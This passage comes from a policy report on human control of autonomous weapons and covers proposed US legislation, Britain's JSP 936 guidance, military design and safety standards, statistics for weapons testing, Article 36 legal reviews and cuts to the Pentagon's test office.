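| Failures | Monitoring and collection of system data | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific rule | No use of AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate |

The requirement for records would put into American law the traceability that negotiators removed from the Geneva text.

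The provision on stopping the weapon could have larger effects. Nobody can supervise or take manual control of a loitering munition after launch if it flies without a radio link. A strict reading of the Senate draft would rule out such a munition, though the directive allows it if the senior officials approve. The Pentagon might argue that a timer or a self-deactivation mechanism is a sufficient way to terminate an engagement. The sponsors probably did not intend to ban a whole class of munitions, since in the same draft they urge the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Congress should settle this before passing the bill, because engineers have to decide early whether a munition will carry a receiver.

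Other members of Congress want wider coverage. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend, rank or attack targets, so it would cover camera-guided munitions like the one in the ambulance example. It would also require accountable individuals for each system. In the House, Don Beyer and three colleagues introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility". Congress therefore has at least three phrases to choose from, two of which include "appropriate".

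The committee's draft had not become law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9, but that a motion to move towards debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July, with 50 votes for and 46 against. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*, that version separately requires updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. Staff of the two armed services committees are negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not enact it before 3 January 2027, both bills expire, and the Democrats who won the House and Senate in November will start again. Reed, whose bill supplied much of the wording, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

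### What a statute would settle

A statute would make the rules harder to undo, because only another statute could abolish the double review once it was written into law. The president ordered a new version of the directive with one memorandum, and the Pentagon could use that version to drop the review before fielding or add a fifth exemption. It would have to tell the defence committees within 30 days, but it would not need their consent.

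Congress could also limit waivers, for instance by requiring each one to expire after a year or to name the weapon and the urgent need. A law that copies the present process would leave the deputy secretary's waiver power unchanged.

Putting "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law would not clarify the phrase. The Pentagon would still decide what is appropriate for each weapon, at least until a court or Congress disagreed. Courts would seldom rule on the question, because a statute about how the Pentagon designs weapons does not by itself give an injured civilian a right to sue. Congress would have to do most of the enforcement through hearings, audits and the defence budget.

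A proposed budget cut could also leave the Pentagon's testing office without enough money to do the work the Senate draft would require. The draft would make the office for operational testing responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

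The strongest argument against a detailed statute is that technology changes faster than Congress can agree on amendments. A rule written for single munitions might fit a swarm badly but stay in force for years. Congress could avoid most of this problem by writing only the procedure into law: the two reviews, the rank of the officials who conduct them, the limits on waivers and an annual public count of decisions. The technical criteria could stay in the directive, where the department can revise them as testers learn how the weapons fail.

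## Official design guidance for engineers

Design guidance explains how to turn policy into engineering requirements and evidence, because a project team cannot design to a word like "appropriate". Most of the guidance published since 2020 covers artificial intelligence in general, so the same document may apply to a targeting program and to software that sorts job applications.

Britain's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, also called Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), is one of the more detailed examples of official design guidance. It is an internal Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024 that is available to the public. It applies to all defence projects that include AI, and uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones.

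The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons probably leaves out software that only proposes targets, but Britain's JSP 936 explicitly covers decision support. The Ministry of Defence is buying a lot of such software. In January 2026 it named 26 companies that will develop decision support for its Asgard targeting programme, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*.

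The ministry requires "meaningful human control" exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". It does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically but considers this unlikely. Compliance therefore depends almost entirely on the engineering and on the people who approve it.

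### What JSP 936 asks of a project

Each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who sets up the other roles and ensures that someone checks the organisation's AI projects. Whoever runs a medium-risk or high-risk project must tell the RAISO about it. Large or risky projects should also have an independent ethics check and an ethics manager, who may also be the safety or quality manager. Each organisation's board must send an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

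Teams must rate the ethical risk of each use of AI by combining likelihood and impact. The rating determines who must approve the project, whatever its cost. Projects with minor or moderate risks are approved within the organisation. Those with major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments, and those with critical risks go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers.

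The rating's weakness is that it measures the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and works as intended. For the camera-guided munition that struck an ambulance in the earlier example, the main safeguard was the operator. A team that assumes operators will catch nearly every error can justify a low rating and get approval from its own organisation, but the experiments on automation bias give little support for that assumption. JSP 936 gives special attention to AI used for "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, but whether such a project goes to the ministry's AI policy unit again depends on its level of ethical risk. Teams could guard against underrating the risk by rating it a second time as if the operator approved everything.

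The compulsory paperwork is extensive. Among other things, a team must:

- state where people are involved in each agreed use of the system, and who is ultimately responsible;
- identify everyone the system affects, including the targets of military action;
- define the operating conditions, and put bounds on the system's behaviour, which may limit its area, time or functions;
- set performance targets and demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the risk;
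- analyse which functions people and machines perform, and show that people remain accountable for the effects;
- analyse the hazards that the AI introduces.

Two of the measures most relevant to operators are only recommended. A team whose software advises an operator "should" identify alternative sources of information and where they come from, and an expert "should" make additional checks when AI supports a risky decision. Independent checks had the best evidence of any safeguard against automation bias, so the ministry would have good reason to make both measures compulsory for targeting software.

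Software engineers normally trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and back. The ministry concedes that machine learning often breaks this link. For example, software derives its rule for recognising an army truck from training pictures, rather than from a programmer. The team must instead show that the training method and data together achieve what the requirement intended. It must also keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification, and tell later users about each model's assumptions and known errors.

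Senior leaders who oversee a system must review its ethical risks and keep evidence for their decisions. When a system passes from developers to an operational unit, the RAISO on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it. This is useful because the person who accepts the risk belongs to the organisation that will bear it. But a RAISO oversees many projects, and an officer who launches a munition may never see what the RAISO signed.

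JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff, who must in turn require suppliers to demonstrate that they are competent to deliver a product that deserves the reliance placed on it. Suppliers that build on commercial or open-source software must argue convincingly that it does not undermine confidence in the result. The origin of all training and test data, including the supplier's, must be documented. However, contracts "should consider" access to the data, algorithms and models, but need not require it. A company could therefore win a contract without granting access, and the ministry might then have to produce the missing evidence itself.

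The RAISO must be satisfied that AI developed abroad meets British policy. This will matter more as Britain buys and shares more software. In August 2026, Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military systems on battlefield data, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026).

### Whether Britain loosened its position in 2026

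On 1 June 2026, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* reported, citing the Financial Times, that British defence officials were considering lifting requirements that people always choose targets. The Greek news site in.gr gave a fuller account of the interview behind this report, in which Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said that it must be possible to remove the person from the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not observe the same limits. He added that this did not contradict official policy.

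Carns seems to have been right about the policy. JSP 936 and the 2022 policy behind it require human involvement that suits the context, but they don't require a person to pick each target. The launch officer in the desert example might already satisfy that wording. Officials could therefore permit more autonomy without changing the wording, by accepting less involvement as appropriate.

The official wording did not change when the prime minister did that summer. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reports that Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that people must be involved in the use of weapons that detect, select and engage targets, and that this involvement must suit the context. His answer followed Britain's decision to join the consensus on further work in Geneva. The ministry had promised to review JSP 936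 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

### American principles, questions and tools

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "governable" principle is the closest to human control. It calls for ways to detect and stop unintended behaviour, and the Political Declaration on military AI later repeated this requirement almost word for word.

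In November 2021, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, turned the principles into questions that project teams answer at three stages.

The planning questions cover whether the team has defined the task, a measure of success and a baseline for comparison. They also cover who owns the data, who will use the system, whom it could harm, and how the team will find errors and go back to an earlier version.

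The questions for development are how somebody could manipulate the data or the results, who may approve changes, who will monitor the system once it is in use, and how others can audit it.

**Deployment:** Do the task and the data still match the original plan? Does the system still pass its tests, and have new harms appeared?

The baseline question is especially useful for weapons. A team that doesn't know how often crews misidentify vehicles without the software cannot tell whether the software helps. JSP 936 similarly allows a team to argue that an AI system is no riskier than the people it replaces. For targeting software, the comparison should cover the total number of errors as well as the rate per target.

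The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office released its Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. It combines such questions with risk assessments and technical tools, which a team can work through from the first idea for a system to its retirement.

These documents differ in legal force. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons makes consistency with the 2020 principles a condition of senior review, so the principles are binding for those weapons while the directive stands. The Defense Innovation Unit wrote its guidelines for its own projects, and use of the toolkit is voluntary. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced that it is withdrawing either, and in October 2026 government auditors were still comparing projects with the department's guidelines on responsible AI.

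A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 covers the use of AI to write software. It requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Teams must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", remain fully accountable for it, and record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. MeriTalk adds that the code must go through reviews and security tests as rigorous as those for human-written code, and that designated officials must be able to audit the AI tools used on proprietary software.

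On a munition, the functions that match targets, enforce the boundary and carry out the abort command would presumably all count as safety-critical. The instruction should prevent an AI coding tool from changing any of them without somebody's approval. But if the tool produces hundreds of plausible changes a day, the reviewer may have too little time to understand each one, much like an operator who approves targets. Neither account of the instruction includes a limit on a reviewer's workload.

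### NATO and Australia

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Members apply them through their own rules. The British ministry reported in 2024 that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. Such a standard could spare suppliers from having to prove the same things separately to each member.

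Australia's defence department issued its policy in March 2026, with three requirements that The Cove lists as lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls. A contributor to The Cove complains that the policy does not yet define an operational standard for a commander who receives a target from software, and drafts five procedures that units could try in the meantime. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and any warning about its data, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike. A unit could adopt this procedure without new software only if the screen already displayed all four items, so engineers need to know about such procedures early.

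### Older standards that bind through contracts

Engineers had rules about dangerous machines and confusing displays long before governments wrote principles for AI. The most relevant are two American military standards, MIL-STD-882E, which covers system safety, and MIL-STD-1472, which covers human factors such as the legibility of a display and the protection of a switch against accidental use. Neither binds a company by itself, but once a contract cites one of them, the buyer can reject work that does not comply. If a contract cites MIL-STD-882E without naming specific tasks, only the standard's definitions and general requirements are compulsory.

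Under MIL-STD-882E, a team identifies each hazard and rates its severity and probability. An accident that could kill somebody is rated "catastrophic", the highest severity category. For software, the team also rates how much control the software has over the hazard. Engineers must analyse and test software more thoroughly when it has more control and when the possible accident is worse.

This standard treats the two munitions in the earlier examples more consistently than the Pentagon's approval rules do. The radar munition would fall into the category with the most software control, because nobody can intervene after launch. The camera munition would probably fall into the next one, because its operator has to act immediately on what the software displays. If a failure could kill someone, the standard requires the highest level of rigour for both categories, including analysis of the code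 itself. The approval rules require senior review for the radar munition but exempt the camera munition.

MIL-STD-882E also ranks ways to reduce risk. Engineers should first try to remove the hazard by choosing a different design, then reduce it by altering the design, then add safety devices, then warnings, and finally rely on procedures and training. An operator's vigilance ranks low in this order. For the camera munition, the team would first consider keeping the weapon away from places where ambulances operate, or adding software that recognises and avoids ambulances.

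The more serious the remaining risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. A programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, but only the military service's head of acquisition can accept a high one.

Britain has equivalent standards, but its older rules do not fully cover AI. The Ministry of Defence notes that the British software safety standard covers only one kind of AI, machine learning, and that the human factors standard does not specifically address AI. Neither of the American standards specifies what share of a machine's mistakes an operator must catch.

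### From "appropriate human oversight" to a test

The Cove summarises the British standard as "appropriate human oversight". The table below applies this phrase to the design of the camera munition, whose operator must approve each strike. All the figures are illustrative.

| Step | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Principle | Appropriate human oversight |
| Hazard | The software labels an ambulance as an army truck, and the operator approves the strike |
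| Requirement | Trained operators reject at least 90% of wrong targets and at most 5% of correct ones. They have at least 20 seconds to examine the picture, which is at most 40 seconds old when they approve |
| Interface | The screen shows the whole scene, the age of the picture and the next most likely type of vehicle. The approval button stays locked for 20 seconds. Without an answer, the munition breaks off |
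| Test | Twenty operators who had no part in the design each judge 60 proposed targets, 6 of them wrong, at the pace expected in combat |
| Pass mark | They reject at least 108 of the 120 wrong targets and at most 54 of the 1,080 correct ones |
| Record | The test report gives the requirement's number, the software version, the result and the official who accepted the remaining risk. In use, the system logs each picture, the viewing time and the answer |

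The requirement applies to the operator and the software together. A very accurate program can still fail the test if its display leads people to approve the few mistakes it makes. Without the limit on correct targets, an operator could pass by rejecting everything. A pass at exactly 108 would still leave considerable doubt about the true rate, so a careful team would run more trials.

The limit on the picture's age also guards against strikes based on outdated data. War on the Rocks mentions allegations that an American strike on a school in Iran relied on such data and that human oversight failed to catch the error.

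Writing these figures down shows that the radio may be too slow. If the operator needs 20 seconds to look and the team allows 10 more for the answer, only 10 of the 40 seconds remain for sending the picture. A link that carries 500 kilobits a second under light jamming can send 625 kilobytes in that time, but a sharp picture of the whole scene might be 2 megabytes, which would take 32 seconds. The team can compress the picture, buy a radio more than three times as fast, or let the munition circle for longer and accept an older picture. If it compresses the picture, it has to check that operators can still make out a red cross.

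The 90 per cent may be unattainable. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer with ample time and an independent source of information still caught only 81 per cent of wrong targets. If the test gives a similar result, the team has to change something other than the display. For instance, it could narrow the target profile or forbid the munition's use on roads that ambulances travel.

Another team could start from the same phrase and require operators to catch only half of the wrong targets. Nothing in JSP 936 or the American guidance would show that this figure was too low. The guidance requires the team to state a figure and someone senior to accept the remaining errors, which for the first team means one wrong target in ten getting past the operator.

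### Do teams follow the guidance?

The best independent evidence is the American audit described earlier, in which four of ten project officials reported a mismatch between their requirements and the guidelines. The sample was small and the officials were describing their own projects, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But officials have little reason to invent a mismatch, and one who had never compared the requirements with the guidelines would probably not report one.

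Most of the evidence for Britain comes from the ministry itself. Its progress report for 2025 found that each major organisation had appointed a RAISO, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. These appointments don't show that any project changed its design. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) record that, a year earlier, the RAISOs were "all in the foothills" and unsure how to find the resources.

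JSP 936 requires the UK Ministry of Defence to disclose when it has used AI to help produce a document, but exempts ordinary office tools where the risk is low. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported that a freedom of information request found no central record of such use and that individual staff check the AI's output. Without a central record, the ministry can hardly tell how well its staff follow the disclosure rule. However, the exemption may cover many of these documents, and a policy paper is very different from a weapon.

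Critics suspect that the system has little practical effect. Computer Weekly reports that the campaign group Drone Wars UK considers the British policy on human involvement too vague to mean anything. The ministry's cover note to JSP 936 lends support to the critics' view, because it calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. Teams may also adapt the requirements if they assess the additional risk. These qualifications make a "must" in JSP 936 considerably weaker than one in a contract. Outsiders also see little of the result, which is partly why a War on the Rocks contributor wants mandatory testing and more openness about how Britain applies its safeguards.

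The paperwork also takes time and money. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) state that "Responsible AI is not free". Training, skilled staff and technical checks all need funding, and a project manager who is already late will be tempted to copy the answers from the last project.

Defenders reply that the questions expose problems while they are still cheap to fix. For example, if the team discovers the conflict over the radio while writing the requirement, it can change a line in the specification. If operators discover it after the factory has built 1,000 munitions, the army has to replace every radio or accept the cropped picture.

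This is a good argument for the guidance, but only when teams use it early. A team that fills in the forms after choosing the radio will have a record of the problem but little money left to correct it. JSP 936 therefore requires teams to assess ethical risk at the outset. The savings are plausible but unproven, because no public study seems to have compared projects that did this with projects that did not.

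## Testing and legal review before a weapon is fielded

Verification checks whether engineers built a weapon to its specification. Validation checks whether it does what its users need, which it may not do even if it meets the specification. Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can use it successfully in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and a weapon that passes validation can still fail this test.

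The specification for a loitering munition that searches for one type of air-defence radar might require it to turn back at the edge of its search area and to dive only on signals that closely match those in its library. To verify this, engineers send it to the boundary many times and feed it signals on either side of the matching limit. Even if it passes, validation might reveal that the weather radar at a civilian airport also falls within the limit, because the specification set it too loosely. After the engineers correct the limit, soldiers might take the munition on a night exercise in which a tired crew enters the search area's coordinates in the wrong order. The engineers' own tests would probably have missed this problem, because engineers know the right order.

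The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires "rigorous" verification and validation and "realistic" testing to give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon. The earlier version required these measures to "ensure" the result. Scharre (2023) called the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more accurate, since no series of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war.

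### Why nobody can test everything

Suppose ten things affect whether a munition recognises a vehicle correctly: light, weather, season, ground, traffic, viewing angle, distance, camouflage, jamming and wear on the sensor. If testers divide each into only four levels, there are 4^10, or about a million, combinations. At ten trials a day, trying each combination once would take 287 years.

With a few dozen trials, testers can cover every pair of conditions at least once. This finds most faults caused by one or two conditions, but it could easily miss a fault that appears only when low sun, snow and a camouflage net occur together.

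Machine learning makes untested conditions more worrying. An engineer can read ordinary code and show that it treats all distances above 500 metres alike, so one test covers many cases. Software trained on images contains no such rule to read. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the methods are still emerging. The enemy also chooses some of the conditions in which a weapon operates, and will look for ones the testers left out.

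### What a clean test record shows

Earlier sections gave the number of trials needed to rule out various error rates. The formula behind those numbers is short. If a weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely, but a moderate one may not. Testers therefore look for the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

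*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Estimate from 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Thirty live firings without a failure are compatible with a weapon that fails almost one time in ten, though its true failure rate could also be zero. Showing a rate below one in a thousand takes 3,000 firings without a failure. If each firing costs $100,000, thirty cost $3 million and 3,000 cost $300 million.

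One failure in 30 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 15 per cent. To show a rate below one in a thousand, a team needs about 4,700 trials if one fails, compared with 3,000 if none fail.

The formula is also valid only if testers report every series of trials. A weapon that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 21 per cent chance of completing 30 trials without a failure. If the manufacturer runs five such series and shows the buyer only the best, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 70 per cent. A buyer can prevent this by requiring the manufacturer to register each series before it begins.

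Trials are seldom fully independent. Thirty firings on one range in a dry week provide a lot of evidence about how a weapon performs there in dry weather, but very little about how it performs in fog. An army that wants to show a failure rate below 1 per cent in each of ten kinds of conditions needs about 300 trials without a failure in each, or 3,000 altogether.

For much less than the cost of live firings, testers can carry the munition's sensor on an aircraft, without a warhead, past thousands of vehicles and record which ones the software would have attacked. These flights provide good evidence about false matches but don't test the dive or the fuze.

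### What simulation adds

A computer can run a million simulated attacks in the time it takes to prepare one live firing. It can simulate conditions that testers cannot arrange safely, such as a crowd of civilians around the target, and repeat the whole set of attacks for each new version of the software.

A million simulated runs without a failure put an upper bound of about three in a million on the failure rate in simulation only. The real failure rate may be higher by the share of situations in which the simulated weapon succeeds and the real one would fail. If the programmers left the glare from a wet road out of the simulation, running it more times will not show how glare affects the sensor.

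Testers can estimate that share by predicting the result of each live trial in the simulator and comparing it with what happens. But by the same formula, a simulator that correctly predicts 30 out of 30 live firings could still be wrong in up to 9.5 per cent of similar cases. Thousands of sensor flights would reduce this uncertainty for recognition, but not for the rest of the attack. Simulation is perhaps most useful for choosing the conditions for live trials, because it can identify those in which the weapon comes closest to failing.

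In a report on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. An image recogniser can score better on a test set and still help its crew less, for instance if its remaining errors all involve ambulances. CNAS also recommends that the Pentagon adapt its safety rules for tests, since the risk to human life differs when a system has no crew. Adapting them could make more live trials affordable.

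### When a software update reopens the question

Strictly speaking, 3,000 trials without a failure apply only to the software version tested. Repeating all the trials after each update would make monthly updates impossible, and an army that cannot update its software will be unable to counter new jamming. The amount of retesting therefore has to depend on what the engineers changed.

If a software update only corrects a typing error in a maintenance menu, repeating the standard checks is enough. A new target library or a retrained recogniser needs more testing, because either can alter any decision the weapon makes. Testers can replay the stored sensor recordings from all earlier trials through the new version overnight and examine every decision that differs. They should withhold some recordings from the engineers, who might otherwise tune the software to them, and add fresh trials in the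 conditions that prompted the change. A new type of target or terrain requires a new set of trials and another legal review.

Each version also needs comparing with the last fully tested one, because small changes add up. If every monthly update raised the false-match rate by a tenth, the rate would more than triple in a year.

Designers can reduce this work by keeping the boundary, the timer and the abort function in a small separate program that overrides the recogniser. Updating the recogniser then leaves that program unchanged, so the evidence for the program mostly remains valid.

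### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so it covers imports too. Lawyers usually interpret these circumstances as the weapon's normal or expected use, since almost any weapon can be misused.

Sweden and the United States both began systematic reviews in 1974, three years before the protocol was adopted. The United States has never joined it and conducts reviews under its own policy. Other states with known procedures include Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland. Most of the protocol's more than 170 parties seem never to have disclosed whether they review their weapons. Some may review them privately, because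 Article 36 does not require a state to publish anything.

The legal review of a rifle is fairly simple. Lawyers check that no treaty bans it and that its bullets do not cause unnecessary suffering. They can assume that a soldier can aim it. An autonomous weapon's software does part of the aiming, so the lawyers need test results to judge whether anyone can direct it at a military target.

| What the lawyers ask | What they need from engineers |
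|---|---|
| Does a treaty ban this kind of weapon? | A full description of the warhead and fuze, and of any part that stays active after the attack |
| Would it cause unnecessary suffering? | Data on the injuries it causes |
| Can users direct it at a specific military target? | The target profile, the false-match rate in each tested condition with the number of trials, and a list of conditions nobody tested |
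| Can they limit its effects? | How it enforces its limits, what it does without a link, and how often self-deactivation fails |
| Is this the weapon that the testers examined? | The software version and library used in each test, and every change since |

No treaty sets an acceptable error rate. A lawyer who learns that a munition made no false matches in 30 trials has to decide whether a true rate of up to 9.5 per cent would make it unlawful. The answer depends on where the munition will be used, since that rate may hardly matter over an empty desert but could make the weapon indiscriminate over a suburb.

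Lawyers can therefore approve a weapon with conditions. For the radar munition, they might allow searches of up to one hour in areas where recent reconnaissance found no civilians, using only the tested library. These conditions work only if the launch officer knows about them. Building the one-hour limit into the software is safer than leaving it in a legal memorandum that the officer may never read.

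The procedure has obvious weaknesses. The state that wants the weapon also reviews it, usually in secret, and its lawyers depend on engineers for the facts. When a state imports a weapon, the seller may withhold the recogniser's error rates. The buyer's lawyers then have to commission their own trials, rely on the seller's assurances or refuse approval.

### Why a late review changes little

Suppose lawyers first see a camera-guided munition when 2,000 of them are already in storage. Tests show that the camera confuses ambulances with army trucks in snow. Adding a heat sensor would help, but the casing has no room for one. The lawyers can approve the munition, forbid its use in snow or reject it. Rejection would waste the whole purchase, so they will probably forbid its use in snow, and in a winter war commanders will press them to lift the ban. If the same lawyers had seen the draft requirement,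 they could have asked for the heat sensor before the munition was designed.

An early legal review cannot replace a late one, because it happens before there are test results. The Pentagon's two-stage review is therefore sensible, if the lawyers at the first stage are willing to ask for changes.

Testers face the same difficulty. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) called on the Pentagon to involve testers in planning how to acquire a weapon, to test in repeated cycles and to use digital twins, which are detailed computer models of particular systems. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had acted on none of them, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

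### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Department of Defense's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks the armed forces' own testing. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failing tests. In December 2024 the office issued *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

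Less than six months later, on 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth reduced the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant functions that no statute required and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

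Unnamed sources gave another reason in Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025), though no document confirms it. They said senior leaders resented the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the president's missile defence project.

Published counts of the earlier staff differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, while the figures by department in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89. On the lower count, positions fell from 89 to 30 in June 2025 and recovered to 45 by January 2026. The list of programmes the office oversees shrank from 265 to 173, partly because the Pentagon cancelled or merged some of them. The office therefore went from about three programmes per position to nearly six, then to about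 four.

The remaining staff told the GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also lost access to test data for about two months. Their colleagues had just lost their jobs, which may have affected their views. The auditors identified a risk but no faulty weapon that had reached troops, though such a fault might not show up until a war. They also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

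Autonomous weapons could also fall outside the office's mandatory oversight because their programmes cost too little. The law requires the office to oversee programmes that cost more than $525 million to develop or $3 billion to buy, in 2020 dollars. An order for 100,000 attack drones at $20,000 each would cost $2 billion, which is below the purchase threshold. The office can add smaller programmes to its list, but in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and new weapons. Staff worried that the armed forces might use that route to avoid tests.

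By the end of July 2026 the office had also removed its annual reports from its public website. An official said that adversaries could use artificial intelligence to build profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This concern is plausible for new reports but weaker for old ones, which anyone could have copied while they were online. Warren and her colleagues replied that the law requires an unclassified version. They asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts, which they argued endanger troops and waste public money. Congress had already required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. A statement accompanying the 2026 spending law also gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected its testing, but the office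 had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

### The counter-drone memorandum

On 2 October 2026 the Pentagon released a memorandum, dated 28 September, to speed up the use of weapons against drones. It bars the armed forces from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to a Pentagon release carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and share them. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials must use relevant test results from other services and grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk.

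These rules matter for human control because some counter-drone guns can find and fire at targets by themselves. A supervised gun that protects a staffed base from sudden drone attacks is exempt from senior review, so the main checks it has to pass are the tests, the safety review and the legal review.

Officials argue that people also die when approval is slow. Unidentified drones have flown over American bases, and a commander who waits months for permission to use a tested weapon has no protection in the meantime. The spokesman for the task force that coordinates this work said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Repeating an identical review also wastes testers' scarce time. The task force adopted standard test guidelines in March, which should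 make one service's results more useful to another.

The critics of the test office cuts argue that haste can leave a fault undiscovered until it harms someone, and the same is true here. Suppose a base would suffer three drone attacks during a six-month delay, and a new gun would stop two of them. Suppose also that 500 light aircraft would pass nearby in that time, and that the gun mistakes one in a thousand for a drone. The chance of at least one mistake is about 39 per cent, though a supervising sailor or soldier might prevent the shot. An official needs to estimate both the attacks stopped and the risk of a mistake to decide, and 30 trials without an error are too few to show that the error rate is anywhere near as low as one in a thousand.

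The memorandum leaves the important judgments open. It does not say whether a software update counts as a material change, and nobody can be sure an update creates no new risk without testing it. A gun that moves from a desert base to one beside an airport arguably has the same use. Ten days may be enough to review a jammer that resembles one the lawyers have already approved, but too short for a gun with a newly trained recogniser. Lawyers can delay the start of the 10 days by asking for missing test results, but someone will then have to explain the delay they caused. Officials must justify each refusal in writing, but the published accounts mention no similar duty for approvals.

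Hegseth issued a corrected version, dated 5 November, of the counter-drone guidance. It removed references to a deputy general counsel and a line about coordinating "a fielding review" with that lawyer's help, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the task force also responsible for removing delays. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change.

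In April, the department's inspector general had already begun to examine whether the armed forces follow the task force's policy on testing, buying and using these weapons. The notice, the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services' Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026), allows the inspectors to revise their objective, so they could still examine how the new deadlines affect the reviews.

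## Funding rules and contract terms that require human control

A ministry can make human control a condition of funding. It has the most leverage before it signs a contract, while companies are still competing and can change their designs cheaply.

### Where a buyer can apply pressure

In the earlier design example, the operators of a camera-guided munition had to reject at least 90 per cent of wrong targets. A ministry could pursue that aim at seven points.

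| Point | What the buyer does | What the supplier does differently |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility for funding | Refuses money for certain weapons | Drops the forbidden function, or pays for it alone |
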